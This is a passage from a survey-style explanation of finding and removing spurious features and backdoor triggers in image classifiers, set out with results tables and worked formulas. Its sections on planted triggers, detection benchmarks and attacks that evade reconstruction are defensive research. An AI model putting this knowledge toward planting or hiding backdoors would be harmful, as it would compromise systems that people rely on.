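In 2023, Bontempelli and colleagues first tested ProtoPDebug on five bird species. They added coloured squares to the training photographs of three species, a different colour for each, and left the test photographs clean. With one forbidden example per colour, ProtoPDebug matched a network trained without squares. IAIA-BL's loss with three annotated images did no better than an ordinary ProtoPNet, and it still fell short of ProtoPDebug when every training image was annotated.

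That is good evidence that the repaired network had learned to recognise the birds, but weaker evidence that it ignored the squares, because no test photograph contained one. A photograph of an albatross beside another species' square would have tested this directly.

The second test used natural backgrounds. The researchers swapped the backgrounds between photographs and repaired the model for the five species whose classification worsened most. In each round, ten people recruited online judged whether a highlighted region covered part of the bird or only background. They took about six seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time.

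The original network had learned to identify two species by branches and a third by sky. After the first correction, it mostly avoided these backgrounds but started using the sea for another species. In the 2022 preprint, a chain replaced branches in one species' prototypes. Forbidding one background leaves the others available to the network, and the frozen layers still represent them all.

People accepted all the prototypes after two corrections. By then, the number of regions that showed only background had fallen from 19 out of 97 to 3 out of 78. It didn't have to reach zero, because people could accept a prototype if the image that activated it most strongly looked right.

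In the 2023 published version, the average F1 for the five species rose from 0.56 to 0.69, compared with 0.62 in the preprint. The gains ranged from 0.01 for one species to 0.26 for two others. The researchers chose these five species for their large errors, so species whose classification depends less on the background would probably gain less.

The third test was to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The training data had 250 positive and 7,390 negative images, and the test images came from other collections. The researchers inspected the prototypes themselves and forbade those that were obviously wrong, such as ones showing arms or areas outside the body. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 in 2023, but only to 0.40 without the remembering loss.

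F1 doubled, but from a very low level. The test set had 597 positive and 1,147 negative images. If F1 is the average over the two classes, as in the test with coloured squares, a network that called every image positive would score about 0.26, and tossing a coin would score about 0.49. The original network called far too many images positive, and correcting that may account for much of the gain. The final network was only slightly better than chance by this measure, so it may well have still relied on spurious features that the researchers didn't recognise.

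### Choosing a different last layer

ProtoPDebug must retrain the network after each round of feedback, so the user has to wait to see the result. Donnelly and colleagues designed Proto-RSet to avoid this wait. It keeps the convolutional layers and prototypes fixed and computes in advance which last layers fit the training data almost as well as the best one. Statisticians call such a collection of models a Rashomon set.

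Let w be the list of weights in the last layer, w* the list with the lowest training loss, and ℓ(w*) that loss. Each prototype counts only towards its own class, so 2,000 prototypes have 2,000 weights. Close to w*, the loss is approximately

ℓ(w) ≈ ℓ(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights change. If θ is the highest loss the user will accept, usually 10% above the minimum, the acceptable weights satisfy

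(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2(θ − ℓ(w*))

The acceptable last-layer weights form an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) centred on w*. Deleting prototype j means setting its weight to zero, and the lists of weights with w_j = 0 form a plane. The points where this plane cuts the ellipsoid are the acceptable last layers that don't use prototype j. They form a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can delete another prototype in the same way. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, every acceptable last layer uses that prototype, and the software doesn't allow the deletion.

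With two prototypes, the left side of the inequality is h₁₁a² + 2h₁₂ab + h₂₂b², where a and b are the changes in the two weights. Suppose both weights start at 1, and h₁₁ and h₂₂ are both 0.2. If the lowest loss is 0.50 and the limit is 0.55, the right side is 0.10. Deleting the first prototype makes a = −1.

| How the two prototypes respond to training images | h₁₂ | Best change in the second weight | Left side | Can the user delete the first? |
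|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | No |
| Almost identically | 0.18 | +0.9 | 0.038 | Yes |

In the second case, the model relies on the remaining prototype instead, and that prototype's weight rises to 1.9. Donnelly and colleagues show a real example in which deleting one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different.

This is useful if the deleted prototype was merely confusing. But if it responded to a coloured square, its most likely replacement is a prototype that responds to the same training images, possibly because of the same square. Proto-RSet guarantees that the deleted prototype has no weight and that the training loss stays low, but not that the fault is gone, and the fixed convolutional layers still contain it.

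### Thirty-one people and a hundred coloured squares

Donnelly and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on a network that classifies 200 bird species. They added a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 species, using a different colour for each species, and left the validation photographs unchanged. They then asked 31 participants to delete every prototype that focused entirely on a square.

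They deleted an average of 80.8 prototypes and took 33.6 minutes, of which Proto-RSet's calculations took 2.1. The researchers then applied other methods to the same choices. The table gives the average computing time and the change in accuracy on clean photographs, with standard deviations.

| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
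| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Deletion alone | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Deletion and refitting with a penalty | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug and four times as fast as refitting the last layer with a penalty on the weights of deleted prototypes. This refitting preserved accuracy equally well, but the penalty only reduces those weights, so some can remain small but nonzero.

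For one participant, the researchers also counted the prototypes that still focused on a square after the repair. These prototypes made up 0.5% of the total with Proto-RSet and 6.3% with ProtoPDebug. The participant hadn't deleted any of the seven that remained with Proto-RSet.

The study provides little evidence of how well people notice faults, because participants knew what to look for and the researchers rejected 20 of 51 submissions, either for finding too few of the faulty prototypes or for deleting too many from photographs without squares. The average participant deleted about three times as many prototypes as the 27, out of 1,509, that the researchers had identified as clearly faulty before the study.

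The small drop in accuracy also doesn't show that the repaired network ignored the squares. A square prototype contributes little to the score of a clean photograph, so deleting it should hardly change accuracy on such photographs, even if other prototypes also respond to squares. To check, the researchers would have needed to test the network on photographs with the wrong species' square. The drop does show that deletion didn't make the network better at recognising birds, even though they had chosen a network that did much worse on clean photographs than on its training data.

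Proto-RSet, the software that warned against deleting one last prototype from the skin-lesion classifier described earlier, judges whether a prototype is necessary by the loss on the training data. If a spurious feature strongly predicts the class in that data, the prototype that detects it will look necessary, so Proto-RSet may block the removal of the worst faults.

When no acceptable last layer is left, Proto-RSet can add new prototypes from randomly chosen latent patches of the training images. The new prototypes may capture something about the lesion that the old ones missed, but they come from the same convolutional layers and could bring back the fault.

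A prototype may also be hard to delete because it responds to both a lesion and a mark beside it. *Personalized Interpretability* describes a way to split such a prototype in PIP-Net. The user sorts the prototype's patches into two groups. The program then copies the prototype and trains each copy to respond to one group, with the rest of the network frozen. The user could then delete only the copy that responds to the mark. However, the method is meant to make prototypes clearer, and its tests measure how consistent they look, not whether splitting them helps remove a fault.

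### Learning from ratings

Li, Netzorg and colleagues automate part of the inspection in *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (2024). Online workers rated highlighted bird photographs from 1 to 5, mainly by how well the highlighted region overlapped the bird. The researchers used 500 of these ratings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two highlighted images people would prefer. Its predictions were right 90% of the time.

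The method, R3-ProtoPNet, first moves mediocre prototypes towards patches that the reward model scores highly. It then replaces the worst prototypes with randomly chosen training patches whose scores pass a threshold. Finally, it retrains the whole network with the usual ProtoPNet loss. In 2024, one version's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 50.4% after the first two steps and rose to 79.6% after retraining. Retraining was essential because the original features and weights didn't suit the new prototypes.

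The activation maps don't suggest that retraining on the same photographs brought the backgrounds back, the way refitting brought back the yellow square. The average share of strong activation that fell on the bird rose from 73% to 86% after the first two steps and was about 87% after retraining. But the maps are enlarged, and the final loss doesn't penalize the convolutional layers for mixing background information into the patches on the bird.

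A reward model also repeats the mistakes of the people who rated the images. Li and colleagues warn that it might penalise texture or contrast that looks confusing but helps the network classify correctly. It could also give a high score to a prototype that highlights a bird's head while responding to compression artefacts, because the raters would have seen nothing wrong.

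## How prototypes compare with other ways of finding faults

Most other ways of finding faults work on an ordinary classifier, without a prototype network. But many of them need something an inspector may not have, such as an image that contains the trigger or spurious feature. Researchers have rarely tested these methods and prototype networks on the same planted faults, so it is easier to compare what they need than how well they work. In the table, the affected class is the one that the trigger or spurious feature makes the network choose.

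| Method | Data it needs | What the user must already know | Who or what finds the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting prototypes | Training images, to display the prototypes | Nothing about the fault | A person |
| Heatmaps | Images that contain the fault | In practice, what to look for | A person |
| Grouping explanations | Labelled training images | Nothing about the fault | A program, then a person |
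| Concept bottleneck model | Usually images labelled with concepts | A name for the fault | A person |
| Feature synthesis | Few images or none | Usually the affected class | A person |
| Trigger reconstruction | Some clean images | Nothing, if the trigger is small | A program |
| Prototype-guided defence | Some clean images | The affected class, which a program can estimate | Nobody, because a program repairs the network directly |
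| Trigger directions | Pairs of images with and without the trigger | The trigger | Nobody, because the user already knows it |

### Heatmaps and faults that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help someone detect a fault without knowing beforehand what it is. They planted three spurious features (a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each feature went with a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

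They first checked that the networks relied on these features. They took images without the feature that a network assigned to some other class, added the feature, and counted how many switched to the affected class:

spurious score = images that switch / images tested

If adding a tag changes the network's prediction for 180 of 200 X-rays, the score is 0.90. A network counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 on a planted feature, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 on all of them. Many studies of prototypes lack a check like this.

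Next, they compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the 2022 results for hand X-rays and the hospital tag. An ideal map for a faulty network would mark only the tag.

| Heatmap method | Faulty network, tag present: similarity to the ideal map | Normal network, tag present: similarity to the ideal map | Tag absent: similarity between the two networks' maps |
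|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the faulty network used it, but also highlighted it fairly strongly when the normal network did not use it. On the dog photographs in 2022, gradient maps matched the ideal map better for the normal network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a fault.

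The last column applies when an inspector has only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues treat values from 0.2 to 0.4 as a rough sign of weak similarity, so the two networks' maps looked different for three of the methods. But an inspector normally has only one network, with no normal version to compare it with. The differences also can't point to a tag that isn't in the picture, the same problem as in the example of the sheep and the red square.

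Prototypes could show the tag because they come from training images. They have no such advantage for the blurred background, which the heatmaps also failed to reveal reliably in 2022. A blurred patch of background, like compression artefacts, doesn't look much like a fault.

### Would people reject the faulty network?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told one group about possible spurious features and the other nothing. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user illustrates with example images. Others saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings from 2022.

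| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led uninformed people to reject the faulty network, and that only TCAV led informed people to reject it. That is a fair summary, although all three explanations lowered the uninformed group's median rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3. This group may have suspected a fault without being sure enough to reject the network.

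When shown influential training images, the method in this study most like prototypes, people gave the faulty and normal networks the same median rating, whether or not they had heard about spurious features. This is discouraging for prototypes, but the method shows whole photographs without marking a region, and the user has to start from an image that contains the fault. A prototype with a good picture would mark the tag itself. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large 2021 study in which heatmaps helped people no more than the nearest training images did.

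Post hoc methods had looked better in a 2020 study by some of the same researchers. Many of the methods could expose a spurious background in a classifier of birds and dogs, but people in that test knew about the feature in advance. Most demonstrations with prototypes have the same weakness.

A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), measured how much information explanations contain about whether a network depends on a planted artefact. It found that explanations often contain a lot of this information, but in a form that people can't perceive. A program might therefore be able to detect a network's faults from explanations that look harmless to a person.

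### Hospital tags and bright lines on chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) compared five post hoc methods with a network that has a built-in explanation, using the task of recognising cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the training images with the disease, and to the same share of the test images. The networks scored better as this share rose, and almost perfectly at 100%.

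The network with the built-in explanation was Attri-Net. For each disease, it generates a map of the evidence in the image, then classifies the image by applying a simple weighted formula to that map. Like a prototype network, it calculates its answer from the explanation. The post hoc methods explained an ordinary ResNet50.

Sun and colleagues measured how much of the planted mark each explanation found:

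confounder sensitivity = pixels of the mark among the top 10% in the map / all pixels of the mark

If a tag covers 1,000 pixels and 700 of them are in the map's top 10%, the sensitivity is 0.7. A map that ranked pixels at random would average about 0.1. The evaluation used only images for which adding or removing the mark changed the prediction, so the mark was known to matter.

Attri-Net gave the most balanced results in 2023, followed by SHAP, a post hoc method that estimates how much each region contributes by hiding different combinations of regions. SHAP was very good at finding tags but poor at finding the bright lines, perhaps because a tag is small enough to fit inside one of its regions. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the mark, so its maps were little help in detecting the fault.

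Sun and colleagues take Attri-Net's result as support for Rudin's view that interpretable networks are the more promising approach. It offers some support, but they tested only one interpretable network, and SHAP was explaining a different classifier. They didn't test a prototype network, and they measured overlap with a mark whose position they knew. They say tests with people would be the ultimate assessment.

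A later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), tested a method closer to global inspection. Attri-Net keeps a class centre, a typical evidence map, for each disease. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays with cardiomegaly, and it was clearly readable in that disease's class centre. It was also faintly visible in the centre for edema, a build-up of fluid, although they hadn't added it to that class. They think this is because the two diseases often occur together.

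As with a prototype, an inspector could have found that text without choosing a particular X-ray. A class centre should work best for a mark always in the same place, because it would blur a sticker that moved around. A prototype could still match the sticker wherever it appeared.

### Grouping explanations from an ordinary network

A person can't look through heatmaps for thousands of training images, so SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) groups them first. It computes a heatmap for every image in a class, shrinks the heatmaps, and measures how similar each pair is. It then uses these similarities to find groups of images, and a person examines one or two examples from each group.

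The grouping starts with a table of similarities, W. Let D be a table with each image's total similarity to the others on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. SpRAy calculates

L = D − W

and finds the eigenvalues of L, which are numbers that describe its structure. The number of eigenvalues at or near zero tells the user how many well-separated groups there are. Suppose two horse heatmaps highlight the animal and two highlight a watermark. If the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups.

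SpRAy can reveal an unsuspected fault, but only if the fault changes the heatmaps enough for them to form a group. In 2023, Gautam and colleagues planted yellow squares on traffic signs and found that grouping by the maps of ten prototypes worked far better than grouping by SpRAy's single map.

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) groups explanations by concepts instead of pixels. Its method, PCX, adds prototypes to an ordinary network after training. Each prototype represents a typical way the network recognises a class, such as identifying a flamingo by its feathers, red colour and water. A prototype doesn't represent a single part of the image, and it doesn't affect the class scores.

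PCX treats each unit in one layer of the network as a concept. For every training image of a class, it calculates how much each concept contributed to the prediction and puts the results in a list, ν. It then describes all the lists for class k as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters:

p_k(ν) = λ₁·N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂·N(ν; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Here N is a bell curve in many dimensions, μ is the centre of a cluster, Σ describes its spread, and λ is its share of the class. Each centre is a prototype, which PCX illustrates with the nearest training image. For a new picture, the difference ν − μ shows which concepts contributed more or less than usual. In one example, red contributed 3.0 percentage points less to a flamingo prediction than in the prototype, and water contributed 2.0 points more.

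In 2024, Dreyer and colleagues used PCX to examine standard networks trained on ImageNet and found faults that nobody had planted. The networks had linked cats with cartons and buckets, dogs with tennis balls, and lynxes with fences. PCX also exposed labelling errors, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car". Finding these faults is a better example of discovery than finding a planted watermark, but there is no list of all the faults in ImageNet, so we can't tell what share PCX found.

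PCX can also flag unusual predictions automatically, but a common spurious feature looks normal by this measure. If a fifth of a class's training images have a watermark, the watermark may form its own cluster, and a new image with a watermark will fit that cluster well, so a person has to look at the cluster and recognise the fault. A rare trigger is more likely to produce an unusual prediction if the training images used to build the clusters don't contain it.

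PCX suits someone who already has an accurate network and doesn't want to train another. Its explanations are post hoc, though, so the user has to trust the calculation of each concept's contribution as well as the pictures.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model, introduced in 2020, first scores an image on a list of named concepts and then calculates the class from those scores alone. An inspector sees "mane: 0.9, horns: 0.1" instead of a prototype such as a patch of brown hair, and so doesn't have to guess what a picture represents. The original design requires people to label the training images with every concept. Some newer versions take the concepts from a model that connects images with text.

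Names make some faults easy to notice. If "beach" raises the score for a water bird, the inspector knows that the network is using the background.

A watermark can affect the concept scores even if it isn't on the list of concepts. Suppose a network classifies an animal as a horse if its score for "mane" is above 0.5. Most horse images in the training data had a watermark, so the part of the network that detects manes learned to respond to the watermark too. An ordinary cow image scores 0.2 for "mane", but a cow image with a watermark scores 0.6. The network then classifies the cow as a horse and gives a mane as the reason.

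The inspector could catch this by noticing that the cow has no mane. It is much harder to catch with a horse, which does have a mane, so the explanation looks right. The same problem arises when a throat prototype responds to a coloured square, except that here the misleading evidence is a word.

Unnamed features can also pass through small differences in the scores. If horses with a watermark score 0.83 for "mane" and those without score 0.80, the last layer can use the extra 0.03, even though a person would read both as "mane present". Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would prevent this, but it would not correct the watermarked cow's score, which would round up to 1.

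A prototype network doesn't need a list of concepts in advance, so it can learn a prototype for something nobody thought to name. That makes it better suited in principle to unsuspected faults, while a network that uses named concepts is better for faults that people can anticipate. Enouen and Galhotra's tests of both kinds of network don't show which one helps people find more faults.

### Generating pictures of a trigger

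Feature synthesis creates images that strongly activate part of a network. A program might start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the score for "bullfrog". If a smiley face triggers that class, something like a smiley face may appear in the image. Unlike a prototype, a synthesized image doesn't have to come from a training image, so the method can work for a buyer who has only the finished network.

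*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested such methods on a network with 12 backdoors. The trigger was a small patch for four of them, a visual style covering the whole image, such as wood grain, for another four, and an ordinary object for the rest. A fork, for example, made the network more likely to label an image "cicada".

A 2023 study first tested 16 heatmap methods on images that contained a patch trigger, which made the task easy. Most of the methods did not reliably mark the trigger better than a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the change in the score, consistently did better.

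They then tested nine synthesis methods on 1,000 people. For each backdoor, participants saw ten generated pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people saw the pictures from each method, and another 100 saw pictures from all nine. With the best single method in 2023, participants chose correctly 49% of the time.

Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses. If a share k of answers came from people who recognised the trigger and the rest were guesses, then

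k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49

which gives k = 0.42. The average also hides a large difference between triggers. None of the methods worked for styles in 2023. If people were only guessing on those four, they must have got about 67% right on the other eight.

The best methods search for patches that make the network give the wrong answer. One of them, SNAFUE, then searches a collection of 265,457 pictures for natural photographs that produce activity inside the network similar to that produced by the patches, because people find photographs easier to describe than generated images. This is a little like searching for a prototype's nearest image patches, but it starts from a known weakness of the network.

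The benchmark led to a competition, which Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. Entrants tried to beat the 49% record, and one team did so with an improved version of an earlier method. Entrants could also look for four more backdoors whose secret triggers were ordinary objects. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition's website, each entrant could make only one guess per trigger.

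| Entry in 2024 | Kind of evidence | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Generated patches | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Words | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | Generated pictures with descriptions | 3 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Generated pictures | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Natural photographs | 1 of 4 |

These results are impressive because the triggers were weak. In 2024, the four secret objects changed the network's answer to the planned class only 17.6% to 40.0% of the time. But the entrants were researchers who knew that backdoors existed, and the two most successful entries compared the network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for instance, looked for words that affected the backdoored network more than an ordinary ImageNet network. A buyer of a specialised medical classifier may have no clean version to compare it with.

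One entry, Prototype Generation, creates pictures that represent what the network has learned about a class. Despite its name, it doesn't use stored examples. Its designers found that strong natural features tended to hide the triggers, which could become a bigger problem in a search through many classes.

Across the 2023 and 2024 tests, at least one method helped people find every patch and every ordinary object, but the style triggers remained very difficult to find. People would probably have trouble recognizing those from a prototype's picture too.

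### Reconstructing a trigger automatically

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, introduced a simple way to look for backdoors without a person. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes clean images of other classes switch to that class. The change consists of a mask m, which says where to alter the image, and a pattern δ, which says what to put there:

altered image = (1 − m)·x + m·δ

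The program chooses m and δ to minimise

(average loss when the correct answer is taken to be class t) + λ · (size of m)

where λ sets the importance of keeping the mask small. In a clean network, switching every image to a given class usually takes a large change. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so one class needs a much smaller mask than the others.

Suppose the masks for five kinds of traffic sign cover 310, 40, 290, 330 and 300 pixels, and the 40-pixel mask is for "speed limit". The median size is 300 pixels. The median distance from it is 10 pixels, or 14.8 after the standard adjustment for bell-shaped data. Measured in units of 14.8 pixels, the speed-limit mask is (300 − 40) / 14.8, or about 17.6, below the median. Neural Cleanse flags any mask more than 2 units below the median, so it flags this one.

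The method needs only the network and some clean images, so it covers a case where global inspection of prototypes can't reveal the trigger. It can also find accidental faults. If a watermark makes the network classify any animal as a horse, the method may reconstruct the watermark, but the user couldn't tell from the result whether somebody had planted it.

Neural Cleanse works best on small triggers, and later attacks have made triggers much harder to reconstruct. Casper and colleagues adjusted a successor, TABOR, for large images in their 2023 benchmark, but it did not convincingly help people identify the triggers. Even if nobody can recognise the reconstructed pattern, the program may still identify the affected class correctly.

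### Prototypes as class centres

Amula and colleagues (2025) use prototypes to repair a network. Each prototype is a class centre, the average position of a class's images in one of the network's layers. It has no corresponding picture for a person to inspect. The user needs a small set of clean images and must know the affected class, which Neural Cleanse can identify.

The idea is that a trigger pushes an image away from its own class and towards the affected one. For an image of class c with features f(x), the method takes the direction from its class centre P_c to the features, and compares it with the direction from P_c to the centre of the affected class, P_t:

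L_s = cosine of the angle between f(x) − P_c and P_t − P_c

The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the class centres are at (0, 0) and (4, 0). An image at (1, 0) has moved towards the affected class and gets a penalty of 1, while one at (0, 1) has moved sideways and gets 0. The program retrains the network on the clean images with the usual loss plus 10 times this penalty.

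The table gives some of the 2025 results. Attack success is how often the network assigns an image with the trigger to the affected class.

| Trigger and images | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ordinary accuracy before | Ordinary accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, traffic signs | 83.9% | 0.0% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Small patch, 200 kinds of object | 94.9% | 18.4% | 57.1% | 48.5% |
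| Tattoo, faces | 72.1% | 2.4% | 78.4% | 86.5% |
| Sunglasses, faces | 86.2% | 5.0% | 93.3% | 71.7% |

The repair worked almost perfectly on the traffic-sign network. When the trigger was a pair of sunglasses, it nearly removed the backdoor, but the network lost more than a fifth of its ordinary accuracy. Another version of the repair doesn't need to know which class is affected. It treats each class in turn as the affected one, and it did nearly as well on most triggers.

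Unlike deleting a ProtoPNet prototype, the method changes the network's hidden layers. But a successful repair doesn't reveal what the trigger was or who supplied the poisoned data.

*From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, which checks a suspect network's answers with a second model and leaves the network unchanged. The second model is trained on images and text, and PRISM also uses class centres that it updates from the images it receives. If the second model gives too little support to the suspect network's answer, PRISM uses the second model's answer instead. PRISM needs neither training images nor access to the suspect network's weights.

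Across 11 attacks on a dataset with ten everyday classes, PRISM cut average attack success from 96.4% to 0.8% and raised accuracy from 92.0% to 93.2%. An attack aimed at the second model, which does the checking, raised attack success to 15.6%. PRISM gave no protection when both models had the same backdoor. The second model must also have learned something about the subject, so PRISM may be less useful for unusual medical images.

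### Removing a trigger's direction

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied how a backdoor works inside a network when the researcher already knows the trigger. They ran pairs of images through the network, one clean and one with the trigger, and averaged the difference in activity at each layer:

r = average of (activity with the trigger − activity without it)

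Adding the resulting trigger direction to the activity for clean images switched the prediction to the affected class for 93.7% of them. Subtracting it from the activity for images with the trigger restored the correct prediction for 53.8%. These tests show that the direction helps cause the behaviour, which a heatmap or a prototype's picture can't show by itself.

They then removed the direction from the network's weights. With r scaled to length 1, each weight matrix W becomes

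W_new = W − r·rᵀ·W

If r is (1, 0), an output of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), so the layer can no longer output anything in the trigger's direction. Across 33 networks, average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. After the repair, the networks correctly classified 64.7% of images with triggers, up from 2.1%. Some triggers distort the image, which may explain part of the remaining gap with clean images.

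Karayalçin and colleagues don't present this as a practical defence, because a model's owner rarely knows the trigger. They also tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone, which worked well for two kinds of subtle trigger but not for patches, the kind people are most likely to recognise in a picture.

Inspecting prototypes could supply the missing information. Someone who found a yellow square among the speed-limit prototypes could paste it onto clean photographs, calculate the square's direction and remove that direction from the hidden layers. This might avoid the failure in Gautam and colleagues' experiment, where the other prototypes kept the backdoor working. No one has tested this on a prototype network, and Karayalçin and colleagues' results come from vision transformers.

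### Which comparisons are fair

The fairest direct comparison is between SpRAy and grouping images by several prototypes' maps, because Gautam and colleagues tested both methods on the same poisoned images and counted how many each found. The comparison supports using prototypes to search training data, but it did not test whether a person would notice the fault.

HIVE compared heatmaps and prototypes using similar groups of people, but the participants judged whether predictions were correct and didn't look for faults. Sun and colleagues tested every method on the same planted marks, but didn't include a prototype network or any human participants. Neither study can show that an inspector would find more faults with prototypes than with heatmaps.

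The 49% from the synthesis benchmark is not comparable with the results of any prototype study described so far. Participants in the benchmark chose from a list that contained the right answer, and the researchers had already directed each method at the affected class. Someone looking through 2,000 prototypes has no such list, and the network may have no fault. But the synthesis methods had no pictures of the trigger to start from, while a ProtoPNet trained on poisoned images may have one among its prototypes.

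Repairs can be compared more reasonably, though only roughly. In 2021, deleting the suspicious prototype barely weakened Gautam and colleagues' backdoor. In 2025, prototype-guided defence completely removed a patch backdoor from a traffic-sign network. The networks and photographs were different, and the newer method retrained the network on clean images. Still, an owner who has clean images and only wants to remove a backdoor has little reason to start by deleting prototypes.

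Adebayo and colleagues' study would be a good model for a direct test. Researchers could train a prototype network and an ordinary network on the same images, confirm with the spurious score that both rely on the planted feature, and give people either prototypes, heatmaps or no explanation. The two networks should have similar spurious scores, or one fault might be easier to find because it is stronger.
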